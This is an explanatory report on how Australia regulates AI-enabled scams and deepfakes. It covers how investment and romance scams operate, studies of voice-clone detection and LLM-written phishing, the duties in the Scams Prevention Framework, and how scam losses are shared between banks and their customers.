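# Australia's Regulation of Deepfakes and AI-Enabled Scams: Who Is Liable and Whether Losses Fall

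## How AI-enabled scams and deepfake abuse work, and who regulates them

A scam is a deception that leads a person to hand over money or personal information. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never said or did. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which includes everything AI generates or alters, even text and the voices of people who do not exist.

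Scammers use deepfakes, but Australian law deals with scam losses and deepfake harm separately. Parliament created the main law on scams, the Scams Prevention Framework (SPF), in 2025. It requires banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to prevent and respond to scams. Sexual deepfakes come under criminal law and online safety law. In November 2026, Parliament added a digital duty of care for online services to the online safety law. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), Australians reported losing $2.18 billion to scams in 2025. Investment scams accounted for $837.7 million of that, more than any other type the Centre identified.

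### An investment scam from first contact to cash-out

The security company Group-IB investigated a scheme that began with an advertisement on Facebook. A deepfake of a respected Australian economist offered stock recommendations, and anyone who clicked was taken to a WhatsApp chat with someone posing as that economist. Group-IB found more than 20 fake personas, all impersonating the same economist.

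When a scam first reaches its target through an advertisement, the platform that sold the ad is best placed to step in, because it can check who the advertiser is and refuse or remove the ad. If the scam starts with a call or text message, the telecommunications company can block the number. Much of the present effort comes after the material is online. In 2025 the National Anti-Scam Centre referred 2,098 advertisements to Google, and over 7,000 suspected scam links on Facebook to its owner, Meta. At first contact, AI adds a convincing endorsement from someone the target already trusts. In SBS's *'New weapon of choice'* (2025), the head of the Australian Banking Association, Simon Birmingham, warned of fake celebrity investment ads and of cloned voices that ask for help.

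Persuasion takes longer and happens mostly out of sight. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a romance or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. It draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in South-East Asian scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust. They followed scripts and moved promising targets to encrypted messaging apps, where the dating site or social network they had met on could no longer monitor the conversation. Senior staff then took over to ask for large sums.

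All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history, and they used face-swapping software to get through brief "verification" video calls. None reported a scam run entirely by AI, which the insiders said was because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling model prices to change this.

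The messaging service can interrupt this stage by closing accounts, even where encryption hides what the messages contain. The companies that host the fake trading website can also interrupt it by taking the site down. These sites typically display invented profits and let the victim withdraw a little money early on as proof. The National Anti-Scam Centre reports that ASIC, the corporate regulator, coordinated the removal of 11,964 phishing and investment scam websites in 2025. But a trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading site cost little more than US$200. Because sites are so cheap to replace, a takedown may protect the people who would have visited that week, but it does not put the operators out of business.

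The victim's bank becomes involved at the payment stage, when it can delay a transfer, question the customer or refuse to proceed. Australian banks are also rolling out Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the money is sent. The warning may not stop a victim who has spent weeks learning to trust the scammer. Martin (2026) reported in *Scam alert* that 30% of scam victims in Commonwealth Bank research had suspected fraud and gone ahead anyway. AI matters less at this stage than at earlier ones. The insiders in the romance-baiting study said their bosses kept the final extraction of money for their most skilled human operators, who could improvise when a victim resisted.

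The scammers then have to move the money before anyone can recall it. It usually lands in a mule account, which someone lends, sells or opens to receive scam money and pass it along. The receiving bank, which holds that account, can refuse to open it or freeze it later. Scammers could use AI at this stage to defeat identity checks. National Australia Bank, for example, now matches a selfie against a government ID when a customer opens an account online, and a good enough synthetic face would pass that check.

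Scammers also move money through cryptocurrency ATMs. Australia had about 20 of these machines in 2019 and has more than 2,000 in 2026. The financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, estimates that 85% of the heaviest users were either moving money under a scammer's direction or acting as money mules. Tasmanian police found that the state's top 15 users were all scam victims, with combined losses of $2.5 million. AUSTRAC has since limited cash deposits and withdrawals at the machines to $5,000 and made scam warnings mandatory.

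Not every investment scam follows this route to the end. Group-IB classed the fake-economist scheme as a pump-and-dump, in which the organisers own shares in a company, persuade victims to buy the same shares and sell at the inflated price. Victims can buy real shares through an ordinary broker, so there may be no mule account to freeze and no mismatched name for a bank to notice. In that case, the platform and the messaging service have a much better chance than the bank of stopping the loss.

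### Experiments on cloned voices and AI-written messages

How much the AI matters depends on whether people can recognise it and whether recognising it would change how they act. Researchers have tested recognition most thoroughly with voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans and tested 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. When a real voice was paired with its clone, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the recordings were of two real people who sounded similar, the median listener answered "same" 11% of the time. The remaining listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI. They identified 61% of the clones but mistook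 about a third of the real voices for AI.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings were of the same person, using recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a voice clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses, ten percentage points below the 69% for two genuine recordings of one speaker. For recordings of two different speakers, the figure was 26%.

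Listeners did not correctly name the speaker in nearly four-fifths of the *VIPBench* trials, and the volunteers in the earlier experiment were presumably strangers to their listeners too. Both sets of results therefore mostly describe unfamiliar voices, and they fit a call from someone posing as a bank officer better than a call from someone posing as a daughter in trouble. A parent's familiarity with the daughter's voice ought to help, but the parent would also be frightened and listening over a phone line, and neither experiment tested those conditions.

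Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked British listeners, in groups of 50, whether each voice was human. The listeners labelled clones human 58% of the time and real voices 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a further experiment, the figures were 70% for clones and 72% for real voices. Generic AI voices, which do not copy a particular person, were labelled human only about 40% of the time.

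That last figure is hard to reconcile with *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people heard scam-call scripts read in generic AI voices and human ones. Their accuracy in telling the two apart was 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. The experiment used only two AI voices and two human readers, so the result may depend heavily on those particular recordings.

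For written messages, the largest test is a field experiment on phishing, the practice of sending messages that trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up their details. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 staff at a German university with harmless imitations. The click rates were:

| Email | Click rate |
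| --- | --- |
| Generic, human-written | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 24.2% |

AI offered no advantage for generic emails, but it made personalised ones cheap, at about US$0.03 each. The human expert did far better but spent seven minutes on each target and wrote to only 100 people.

The size of the AI effect is uncertain. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, argues that the effect is probably larger than measured, because the staff had been trained and warned and the AI models were simple. But the university also let the emails past its spam filter, which a criminal could not count on. The comparison was also uneven, because personalised emails could go only to staff with some public information online, whereas most of the generic emails went to staff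 without any. Among staff who did have a public profile, generic emails drew clicks at rates between 3.3% and 7.6%. Personalisation appears to increase clicks, but by less than the headline ratio of 2.4 or more.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported a smaller experiment from 2024, with 101 participants across four groups. Fully automated personalised emails and emails written by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for a control message.

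Clicking a link is a much smaller step than transferring money. The closest test of whether people will do what an AI asks comes from Gressel and colleagues, who had 22 volunteers chat by text for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. The volunteers believed both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of them and the human partner with 18%, and the volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. The human partners were not professional scammers and had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps on different pretexts. With 22 volunteers, the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the AI was at no disadvantage after a week of conversation, even though it used models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

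People tend to overrate their ability to spot deepfakes. *Human decisions remain the weak link in scam defences* (Martin, 2026) reported Commonwealth Bank research in which 89% of Australians thought they could spot a deepfake scam, but 42% managed it when tested. The bank has an interest in how readers interpret that finding, because the case for it to share a loss is weaker when the loss looks like the customer's mistake. Birmingham told SBS that "customer vigilance is still the best form of defence", but the experiments suggest otherwise. If listeners accept most voice clones and many victims pay despite their doubts, advice to be careful will miss a large share of cases, and controls on advertisements, phone numbers and payments will have to catch them.

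### Who made the payment, and what kind of harm it was

Australian law attaches great importance to who made the payment. In an authorised payment scam, the scammer deceives the victim into making it; British sources call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In an unauthorised transaction, someone else takes money from the account without the customer's consent. A phone call in a cloned voice could lead to either. The payment is authorised if the caller persuades the customer to transfer savings to a "safe" account, but unauthorised if the caller extracts a password and makes the transfer.

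Liability for a loss depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. Under the ePayments Code, which ASIC administers and most banks have signed up to, the bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer contributed to it, for instance through fraud or carelessness with a passcode. The Code gives no such protection to a customer who was deceived into making the payment. That gap is a large part of what the SPF addresses, but the SPF sets duties for businesses and does not promise victims a refund.

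A fake nude image harms the dignity of the person whose face appears in it, but that person may lose no money. They need the image to disappear quickly and its maker to face consequences, so the law on sexual deepfakes relies on removal notices (written orders to take material down) and criminal penalties.

A deepfake can also harm both the person it impersonates and the person it deceives. The economist Stephen Koukoulas, who describes himself as the fourth most impersonated person in Australia, complained in *Meta makes $$$ from deepfake AI scams… then fails to assist victims* that Meta had refused to take down fake AI videos of him on Facebook. An investor who lost money through such a video would be a scam victim under the SPF, but Koukoulas would not, because the SPF protects the people a scam targets. The laws on sexual images don't cover the damage to his reputation either.

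### The public bodies

Treasury, the federal economic ministry, develops the SPF's detailed rules and the codes for each sector. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, Treasury has consulted on a draft code for banks and a first set of rules. Most SPF duties start on 31 March 2027, so the bodies that will enforce them are still preparing.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition and consumer regulator, is the general regulator under the SPF and also supervises digital platforms. The National Anti-Scam Centre has operated within the ACCC since July 2023. It runs the Scamwatch reporting service, passes intelligence to companies and police, and sets up temporary taskforces known as fusion cells. It does not rule on individual complaints or award compensation.

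The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, financial markets and financial services, and it will supervise banks under the SPF. Its work overlaps with the ACCC's on investment scams. According to ASIC's *National Anti-Scam Centre releases its first Investment Scam Fusion Cell Report*, the two agencies jointly led a six-month taskforce from August 2023 to identify and block the services these scams depend on.

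The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates telecommunications and will supervise that sector under the SPF. It already enforces an industry code on scam calls and texts, whereas platforms' existing scam code is voluntary.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) is an independent dispute resolution service, not a regulator, and is free for people who complain. It decides whether a particular victim should get money back, while an SPF regulator can pursue a business that breaks the rules. Banks, telecommunications companies and platforms whose services the SPF covers had to join AFCA by 1 September 2026.

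The eSafety Commissioner is the independent regulator for online safety. The Commissioner can order the removal of intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, but has no part in deciding scam compensation. Police and prosecutors handle the criminal offences.

| Harm | Responsible business | Regulator or decision-maker | Main law or code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised payment scam | Banks, telecommunications companies, digital platforms | ACCC (overall and platforms), ASIC (banks), ACMA (telecommunications); AFCA for complaints | SPF, mostly from 31 March 2027 |
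| Unauthorised transaction | The customer's bank | ASIC; AFCA for complaints | ePayments Code |
| Laundering of scam money | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and ATM operators | AUSTRAC; police | Anti-money-laundering law |
| Sexual deepfake | Platforms, websites and apps that host or generate the material | eSafety Commissioner; police for the person who made or shared it | Online safety law, including the digital duty of care; criminal law |
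| Other deepfake of a real person | Depends on the use | No single regulator | General law, such as defamation |

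## The Scams Prevention Framework: who is covered and what they must do

The SPF has four layers of law. The top layer, the *Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025*, took effect on 21 February 2025 and added Part IVF to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, Australia's main competition and consumer law. The Act sets six broad principles but does not name the industries that must follow them. Instead, a minister issues a designation listing the services the scheme covers. The minister can then make rules, which supply exceptions and operational detail, and a code for each sector, which spells out what its businesses must do.

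The Act therefore bound nobody for its first fifteen months. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* then brought banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms under it. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the designation took effect on 23 May 2026, but most duties start only on 31 March 2027. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* followed on 31 August, and on 24 November the Federal Register of Legislation still listed that version as the latest.

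The codes are not final. Treasury published a draft *SPF Codes Instrument* (2026) in May and took comments until 25 June. The law firm Mallesons expected final versions in the second half of the year (*Countdown to the SPF*, 2026), but there was no sign of a registered code by early December.

The Rules are final but cover little. They contain size tests for digital platforms and exceptions for each of the three sectors. The August version omits two parts of Treasury's May draft (2026), the section on who counts as a bank's consumer and the provisions on the written statements that businesses must give to people who complain.

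In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), twelve consumer and community groups called the May proposals "weak and confusing" after almost five years of promises. Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) gives some support for "confusing". Two ministers are responsible for different parts of the codes, and Treasury released two overlapping drafts, planning to remove the duplication after consultation.

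### What counts as a scam

The Act defines a scam as any direct or indirect attempt to engage someone who uses or might use a regulated service, where a reasonable observer would conclude that the attempt is deceptive and would cause loss or harm if it succeeded. The harm can be a loss of personal information instead of money. The definition does not mention AI, so it covers scams that use a cloned voice in the same way as scams by a human impersonator.

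The deception must also be linked to the regulated service. The scammer might pass something off as that service, impersonate the company that runs it, trick the consumer into using it, or use it to reach the consumer. In the fake-economist scheme that Group-IB investigated, the Facebook advertisement and the WhatsApp chat would each provide that link. If the same deception happened entirely on services that no minister had designated, their operators would have no duties under the SPF.

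The Act protects individuals and small businesses, meaning businesses based in Australia with fewer than 100 employees and annual turnover under $10 million. They need not be existing customers. Someone who receives a text from a scammer posing as a bank is a consumer of that bank's service under the SPF, even if they have never held an account there.

Banks worried about how far this goes. HSF Kramer explain that, on one reading, the Act would have banks owing duties to the world at large, which Australian courts have declined to impose. Treasury's draft Rules would have limited a bank's consumers to people who deal with it directly and people who pay money into it or receive money from it. That would still have protected a victim whose money landed in a mule account at another bank. The final Rules have no separate section on the point, so the breadth of the Act's definition remains unsettled.

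The minister can also make rules that exclude particular conduct from the definition of a scam. The ANAO, the national audit office, lists examples that the government gave when it introduced the bill: fraud that involves no action by the consumer, data breaches, sales of faulty products, and payments made under threat of imminent violence. Most of these would probably not meet the definition anyway. For example, a hacker who drains an account without contacting its owner has not deceived anyone into acting.

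More contentiously, Treasury wants to exclude misleading conduct by legitimate businesses and holders of a financial services licence, because consumer law and financial services law already deal with it. Criminals who impersonate those businesses would still be committing scams. The exclusion would keep banks from policing ordinary disputes between buyers and sellers. But a victim's rights under the SPF would depend on whether the company that took their money was a real business behaving badly or a fraud from the start, which the victim may not know. The August Rules contain no exclusions from the definition.

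### Services inside and outside the scheme

The banking designation applies to authorised deposit-taking institutions, the legal term for banks, building societies and credit unions. It excludes companies that offer only purchased payment facilities, which store money for customers to spend later. Wholesale banks have no separate exception, and HSF Kramer notes that a wholesale bank that deals with any individuals or small businesses comes under the SPF for that part of its business.

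The government planned to exclude telecommunications companies that operate only private lines, reasoning that scammers cannot get into a closed network. The August Rules contain one telecommunications exception.

The digital platform designation covers large social media, internet search and instant messaging platforms. Treasury's guide set the thresholds at an average of 200,000 monthly users in Australia and global group revenue of more than $1 billion, measured each January. The final Rules keep both tests. Because a platform must meet both, a messaging app with millions of Australian users but little revenue, such as one run by a charity, would have no SPF duties. Scammers who need an encrypted app to carry on a conversation will presumably move to apps that are exempt.

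Dating apps and online marketplaces are outside the scheme. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* reports that Treasury confirmed this in December 2025. The main argument for leaving them out is that it avoids undue burdens on industry. Treasury told the government that it would introduce the SPF incrementally and keep the regulation targeted for this reason.

The argument against leaving services out of the SPF is strongest for dating apps. Australians reported losing $139.9 million to romance scams in 2025, and the workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed typically moved their targets from a dating site to a messaging app as early as they could. The messaging company will have duties under the SPF, but the dating company, which could have removed the fake profile before the first message, will not. Leaving dating apps out also fits poorly with one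 of Treasury's aims for the SPF, which was to reduce scams across all services and not just in one part of the economy.

Cryptocurrency exchanges are also outside the SPF for now, although the government has said it may add them later. Much of their anti-scam work is voluntary. Mallesons report that a National Anti-Scam Centre taskforce on job scams referred 836 scammers' crypto wallets to exchanges, and that a later taskforce on romance scams arranged for banks and exchanges to share information about suspicious transactions. These efforts suggest that exchanges can help, but the SPF does not require them to take part.

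DECA (2026), which represents digital-asset businesses, warned that the banking designation creates "strict liability" for banks and will lead them to close crypto companies' accounts in the meantime. The term "strict liability" is wrong, because a bank breaches the main SPF duties only if it fails to take reasonable steps. Account closures are more plausible, because a bank can reduce its exposure to scams by refusing to serve exchanges, and the SPF gives exchanges no duties that might reassure the bank.

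The arguments for and against covering superannuation, Australia's compulsory retirement savings system, are more evenly balanced. AFCA receives relatively few scam complaints about superannuation funds, which supports dealing with banks and platforms first. But the balances are large, and members old enough to withdraw their savings are attractive targets. In February 2026, after a review found significant gaps in funds' defences, ASIC urged them to act immediately. According to Mallesons, the Treasurer has indicated that the SPF may extend to superannuation later. For now, funds that belong to the Financial Services Council, an industry body, must follow its standard on fraud and scams, which became fully effective on 1 July 2026.

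Internet calling is harder to classify. Treasury's draft designation (2025) took its definition of a carriage service from telecommunications law, which does not limit the term to traditional phone lines, so the telecommunications designation probably covers internet calls to ordinary phone numbers. Calls made entirely within an app fit better under instant messaging, if the designation covers them at all. Companies that host fake trading websites fit none of the three platform categories, even though they are among the few businesses that can take those sites down.

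The minister can add any of these services by making another designation, without a new Act. The minister must first consider the scam activity in the sector, how well existing industry efforts are working, and the likely consequences for consumers and businesses.

### The six principles

Every regulated entity must follow the same six principles, whatever its sector. The table gives one duty that the Act imposes under each.

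| Principle | Example of a duty |
| --- | --- |
| Govern | A senior officer must certify in writing each year whether the company's anti-scam policies, procedures and targets comply with the Act |
| Prevent | The company must take reasonable steps to stop other people from using its services to commit scams |
| Detect | The company must take reasonable steps to investigate suspicious activity within 28 days |
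| Report | The company must send the ACCC its intelligence about suspected scams |
| Disrupt | The company must take reasonable steps, within a reasonable time, to stop the suspicious activity or prevent losses from it |
| Respond | The company must run an accessible complaints process and belong to an external dispute resolution scheme |

Under the governance duties, a company must keep records of its policies and of senior officers' decisions about them for at least six years, and give a regulator copies within ten business days of a written request. It must also set its own targets and measure its performance against them. The Act does not require the company to publish the results, so outsiders may learn little from them unless a regulator intervenes.

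The prevention principle requires businesses to do more than act on other people's tip-offs. This matters particularly for platforms such as Meta, to which the National Anti-Scam Centre referred thousands of suspected scam links in 2025. To satisfy the principle, Meta must look for scams itself as well as remove those links promptly.

The reporting principle is the least developed. The Act requires companies to report their intelligence to the ACCC only once rules specify what to include and when to send it, and those rules do not exist yet. The government intends them to take effect by the end of 2027. The ACCC will then be able to pass what it learns to other companies, police and some foreign agencies. For example, a bank could report an account receiving scam money, and a platform could use the information to find the advertisement that sent victims there. Until the rules take effect,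 this exchange will depend largely on voluntary arrangements.

One duty under the last principle is on hold for the same reason. When someone complains about a scam, the company would have to tell them in writing whether it has met its SPF obligations. Victims rarely know what a bank's fraud systems detected or when, so this statement could be their best evidence in a dispute. But the duty applies only when rules prescribe the details, and the August Rules do not. The government will need to make further rules for the statements to be available when most other duties start.

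The draft codes add duties common to all three sectors. According to Mallesons' summary, a company would have to train its staff to identify and support people affected by scams, tell consumers about common scams involving its services, and notify people who may have been affected by one. It would also need reasonable systems to prevent scammers from using its brand or "likeness", a word that might cover a deepfake of its chief executive. Companies would have to cooperate when a complaint involves more than one of them. The sector codes add further duties, such as payment checks for banks and advertiser checks for platforms.

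### Reasonable steps, suspicion and the 28-day protection

Whether a company has broken the law will usually depend on whether it took "reasonable steps". The Act lists five factors to consider: the company's size, the kind of service, who its consumers are, the scam risks it faces, and whether it has complied with the relevant parts of its sector's code. Where a code applies, compliance with it must be the primary consideration.

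A company that follows its code will therefore have a strong case that it has complied, but no guarantee. HSF Kramer notes that the drafts describe the codes as minimum standards, so a large bank or one with riskier customers may have to do more. This arrangement lets the law cover new scam tactics before ministers can amend a code, but a company may not learn that it should have done more until a regulator or AFCA tells it. According to Treasury's explanatory statement for the draft codes (2026), they will start on 31 March 2027 or the day after registration, whichever is later. If the codes are late and the government does not also postpone the Act's general duties, companies could spend some time under the broad standard without a code, the most important of the five considerations, to help them interpret it.

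Several duties begin when a company has actionable scam intelligence, which exists when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an activity connected with its service is a scam. The grounds could come from a consumer's complaint, a suspicious web address, or a phone number or bank account that has featured in earlier scams. The test is objective, so the duties apply if a reasonable company with the same information would have suspected a scam, even if the company left its complaints unread.

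Suppose four people tell a bank they paid for fake bonds and that the money went to the same account. The bank then has reasonable grounds for suspicion. It has 28 days to take reasonable steps to investigate, but it must also take reasonable steps to disrupt the activity within a reasonable time, which may mean hours when money is moving out of the account. It must also try to identify other customers who may have paid into the account. Its response should be in proportion to the evidence. The Act gives the example of a bank that pauses payments after receiving a substantial number of similar reports.

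If the bank is wrong, a legitimate business whose account is frozen could lose far more than the suspected scam was worth. The Act therefore protects a company from civil lawsuits over steps it takes to disrupt an activity while it investigates. The company must act in good faith, comply with the SPF and respond proportionately, which involves weighing the possible losses to consumers against the harm to the account holder if the suspicion is wrong. If the activity turns out not to be a scam, the company must promptly reverse those steps where practicable.

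This protection begins when the intelligence becomes actionable and lasts for at most 28 days, or until the company reasonably believes that the activity is or is not a scam, if that is sooner. A bank that freezes an account on suspicion is therefore protected, but, oddly, one that first concludes that the account belongs to a scammer appears not to be. In practice the bank would probably rely on its contract with the customer, which usually allows it to block suspected fraud. The 28-day limit pressures companies to finish their investigations and stops them from using an unproven suspicion to keep someone out of an account indefinitely.

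Some over-blocking seems likely under this protection, because a company that fails to block a scam risks a penalty and a claim from the victim, while one that blocks an honest customer in good faith risks much less. Treasury showed some awareness of this when its consultation asked whether small businesses that rely on platforms for advertising need more safeguards.

### Regulators and penalties

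The ACCC enforces the six principles in every sector. ASIC, ACMA and the ACCC each enforce the code for their own sector. The minister named ASIC and ACMA in the designation but did not need to name a regulator for platforms, because the Act makes the ACCC the default.

Two regulators could therefore investigate a bank over one failure. If it left a mule account open despite repeated warnings, the ACCC could allege a breach of the disruption principle and ASIC a breach of the banking code. To limit the overlap, the Act requires the regulators to make and publish an agreement on how they will work together. The ACCC can also delegate its powers over the principles to a sector regulator that agrees, which would let ASIC handle an entire banking case. AFCA must tell the regulators about systemic problems and possible serious breaches that it finds in complaints. These reports may be one of the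 regulators' better sources of cases, since a single complaint rarely shows whether a company's systems failed more widely.

The Act has two tiers of civil penalty. The higher tier applies to failures such as not taking reasonable steps to prevent or disrupt scams. Its maximum for a company is the greatest of around $50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of the company's turnover during the breach. The lower tier, which includes breaches of the codes and the governance duties, has a maximum of around $10 million or 10% of turnover, again with the alternative of three times the benefit. Courts can set penalties well below these limits.

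The $50 million figure still appears to be right, despite a change to competition law in 2026. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Doubling Penalties for ACCC Enforcement) Bill 2026*, which passed both houses of Parliament on 26 March, raised the corresponding fixed maximum from $50 million to $100 million for anti-competitive conduct and many consumer law breaches, including misleading customers. White & Case's *Australia increases penalties for competition and consumer law breaches* (2026) reports that the increase applied from 28 March. The SPF is in Part IVF of the same Act as those competition provisions, but that Part is not on the list of affected Parts quoted in Australian Competition Law's *Increased penalties under CCA* (2026). In June, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) still gave the SPF maximum as $50 million per contravention.

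Regulators have milder options too, including infringement notices, public warnings and undertakings that a court can enforce. Consumers can sue for damages. If a court considers both a penalty and compensation appropriate but the company cannot afford to pay both, the court must give preference to the compensation.

### The timetable and the audit of Treasury

| Date | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| 21 February 2025 | The Act takes effect |
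| 23 May 2026 | The designation takes effect |
| 31 August 2026 | Date of the final Rules |
| 1 September 2026 | Deadline for regulated entities to join AFCA |
| 31 March 2027 | Most duties start |
| End of 2027 | Intelligence-reporting duties due to take effect |
| Three years after the first code | Statutory review becomes due |

The government had hoped to move faster. In Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025), ministers said the first sectors would come under regulation by mid-2026. The designation formally met that target, but its transitional provisions postponed most of the duties. The law firm Ashurst reported that, under the same plan, AFCA would have accepted SPF complaints from 1 January 2027, three months before most duties now start.

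The Australian National Audit Office examined Treasury's preparations up to mid-March 2026 and found that Treasury had completed 60 of 163 planned activities. Another 39, nearly a quarter of the total, were delayed. Of these, 15 had major delays, 16 had minor delays, and eight should have started but had not. Among the 51 activities that were in progress or on hold, 31 were running late.

Treasury warned the government that developing the codes quickly could lead to design flaws, and said it would manage the risk by consulting industry closely. It then held the first consultation on the designation and the outline of the codes from 28 November 2025 to 5 January 2026, about five and a half weeks that included Christmas. Its own guidance recommends at least six weeks when it is seeking ideas or checking the direction of a policy. Treasury told the auditors that the Assistant Treasurer had decided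 the timing. By February 2026, Treasury was advising that the compressed schedule had increased the risks, including the risk that ACMA's telecommunications code would not be ready alongside the others.

Given this record, the later start date may help, because a rushed code could have imposed duties that companies could not carry out or left gaps for scammers to use. But the extra nine months only help companies if they know what to prepare for, and with less than four months until 31 March 2027, they are still building systems around drafts.

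The ANAO nevertheless judged Treasury's arrangements for starting the SPF "largely appropriate". Its sharper criticism was that Treasury had no plan for monitoring whether the regulators' combined work was effective, or for evaluating whether the SPF had met its objectives. The ANAO made four recommendations, on risk management, consultation, monitoring and evaluation. Treasury agreed to all of them and said it had concentrated on getting the scheme running first.

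The missing plans matter because the SPF will be expensive. Treasury estimated that it would cost industry $228.8 million in the first year and $88 million a year after that, or about $1.02 billion over ten years. The estimated initial cost was $106 million for 21 digital platforms, slightly more than for 132 banks. Treasury calculated that the SPF would pay for itself if it reduced scam losses by 4.6% from their 2023 level of $2.7 billion. But the ANAO found no agreed baseline data for measuring a reduction, and Treasury had no plans to develop any.

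## Banks: payment checks, fraud controls and existing liability

Until most SPF duties start on 31 March 2027, whether a bank pays for a scam depends on three older sources of law. The ePayments Code divides losses from unauthorised transactions between banks and their customers. ASIC can take a bank to court over poor systems under the conditions of its financial services licence. AFCA can order a bank to compensate a victim where it considers that fair.

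According to Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026), AFCA proposes to accept SPF complaints only about conduct on or after the March start date, so these older rules will still govern earlier losses.

### The ePayments Code and the deceived customer

The ePayments Code protects customers only against unauthorised transactions. Its definition of these excludes any payment that users make themselves or that someone else makes with their knowledge and consent, so it does not cover customers who are tricked into paying (quoted in full in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v HSBC Bank Australia Limited*, Bennett, 2026). The Code also sets rules for how receiving banks handle mistaken payments, such as those sent to a mistyped account number, but those rules do not apply to scams (Bright Law, *What are the obligations of a receiving bank in a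 scam?*).

A customer who reports an unauthorised transaction has much stronger rights. Within 21 days, the bank must either finish investigating or tell the customer in writing that it needs longer. It must finish within 45 days unless there are exceptional circumstances, and must refer to the Code's liability rules when explaining the outcome. Banks choose whether to sign up to the Code, but those that do must promise in their contracts with customers to follow it.

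The two kinds of payment can be very hard to tell apart, as an earlier AFCA decision against HSBC shows. Information Age's *Scam victim scores landmark win over banking giant* reports that a customer, "Mr T", received a text in June 2023 that appeared to come from HSBC and warned of a $740 payment to Amazon. He rang the number in the message and spoke to a scammer, who persuaded him to reveal two passcodes and took $47,178.54. Under the Code, customers bear the loss if they voluntarily disclose their passcodes, and HSBC argued that he had. AFCA disagreed because, according to Bright Law's *Case note*, it found that the scammer's manipulation had involved a degree of coercion that affected Mr T's free will. Mondaq's *Scam lessons from AFCA* reports that HSBC had to repay the loss with interest, plus $5,000 for legal costs and $1,000 for non-financial loss.

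If the same caller had used the same pressure to make Mr T transfer the money himself, the Code would not have protected him. Manipulation can therefore excuse a customer for giving away a passcode but not for making a payment. This distinction is hard to justify by the customer's behaviour, since the customer is equally deceived in both cases. The better justification is the practical one that a bank can reasonably bear the risk of strangers getting into its accounts, whereas refunding every deceived payer would make it an insurer against frauds it may have had no chance to detect.

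In the past, banks rarely compensated scam victims. Paterson and Howell (2024), in *Could a recent ruling change the game for scam victims?*, report that a 2023 ASIC review found that banks detected and stopped only a small proportion of scams and paid very little compensation relative to their customers' losses. The review is about three years old and predates AFCA's powers over receiving banks, so it is better evidence of why the government acted than of how banks behave today.

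### The $35 million penalty against HSBC

On 18 June 2026, the Federal Court ordered HSBC's Australian bank to pay $35 million for three groups of failures, all involving unauthorised transactions.

| Failure | Period | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate fraud controls on transfers between HSBC accounts | May 2023 to May 2024 | $10 million |
| Inadequate systems for investigating customers' reports under the ePayments Code | January 2020 to November 2024 | $22.5 million |
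| No adequate process for telling customers how to regain use of blocked accounts | January 2020 to April 2024 | $2.5 million |

The first failure concerned a system that moved money between HSBC accounts almost instantly. ASIC's *Federal Court orders $35 million penalty against HSBC for scam protection failures* (2026) reports that most of the customer losses occurred through this system, although it carried only 5.4% of online and mobile transactions, excluding bill payments. A scammer who got into a customer's account could send the money to a mule account at HSBC within seconds. HSBC already knew that fast payments were harder to recover and that criminals were using more and more of its accounts to move stolen money.

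HSBC accepted that this system had needed real-time interception, which stops a suspicious payment before it goes through, and fraud rules that drew on better data about who was using the account, such as behavioural biometrics and device identification. Behavioural biometrics compares the way someone types, moves the mouse or touches the screen with the customer's usual habits. Device identification checks whether the phone or computer and its location are familiar, and can detect when someone is using the account from two places at once. HSBC had introduced some of these controls on its other payment systems but took another year to extend them to this one.

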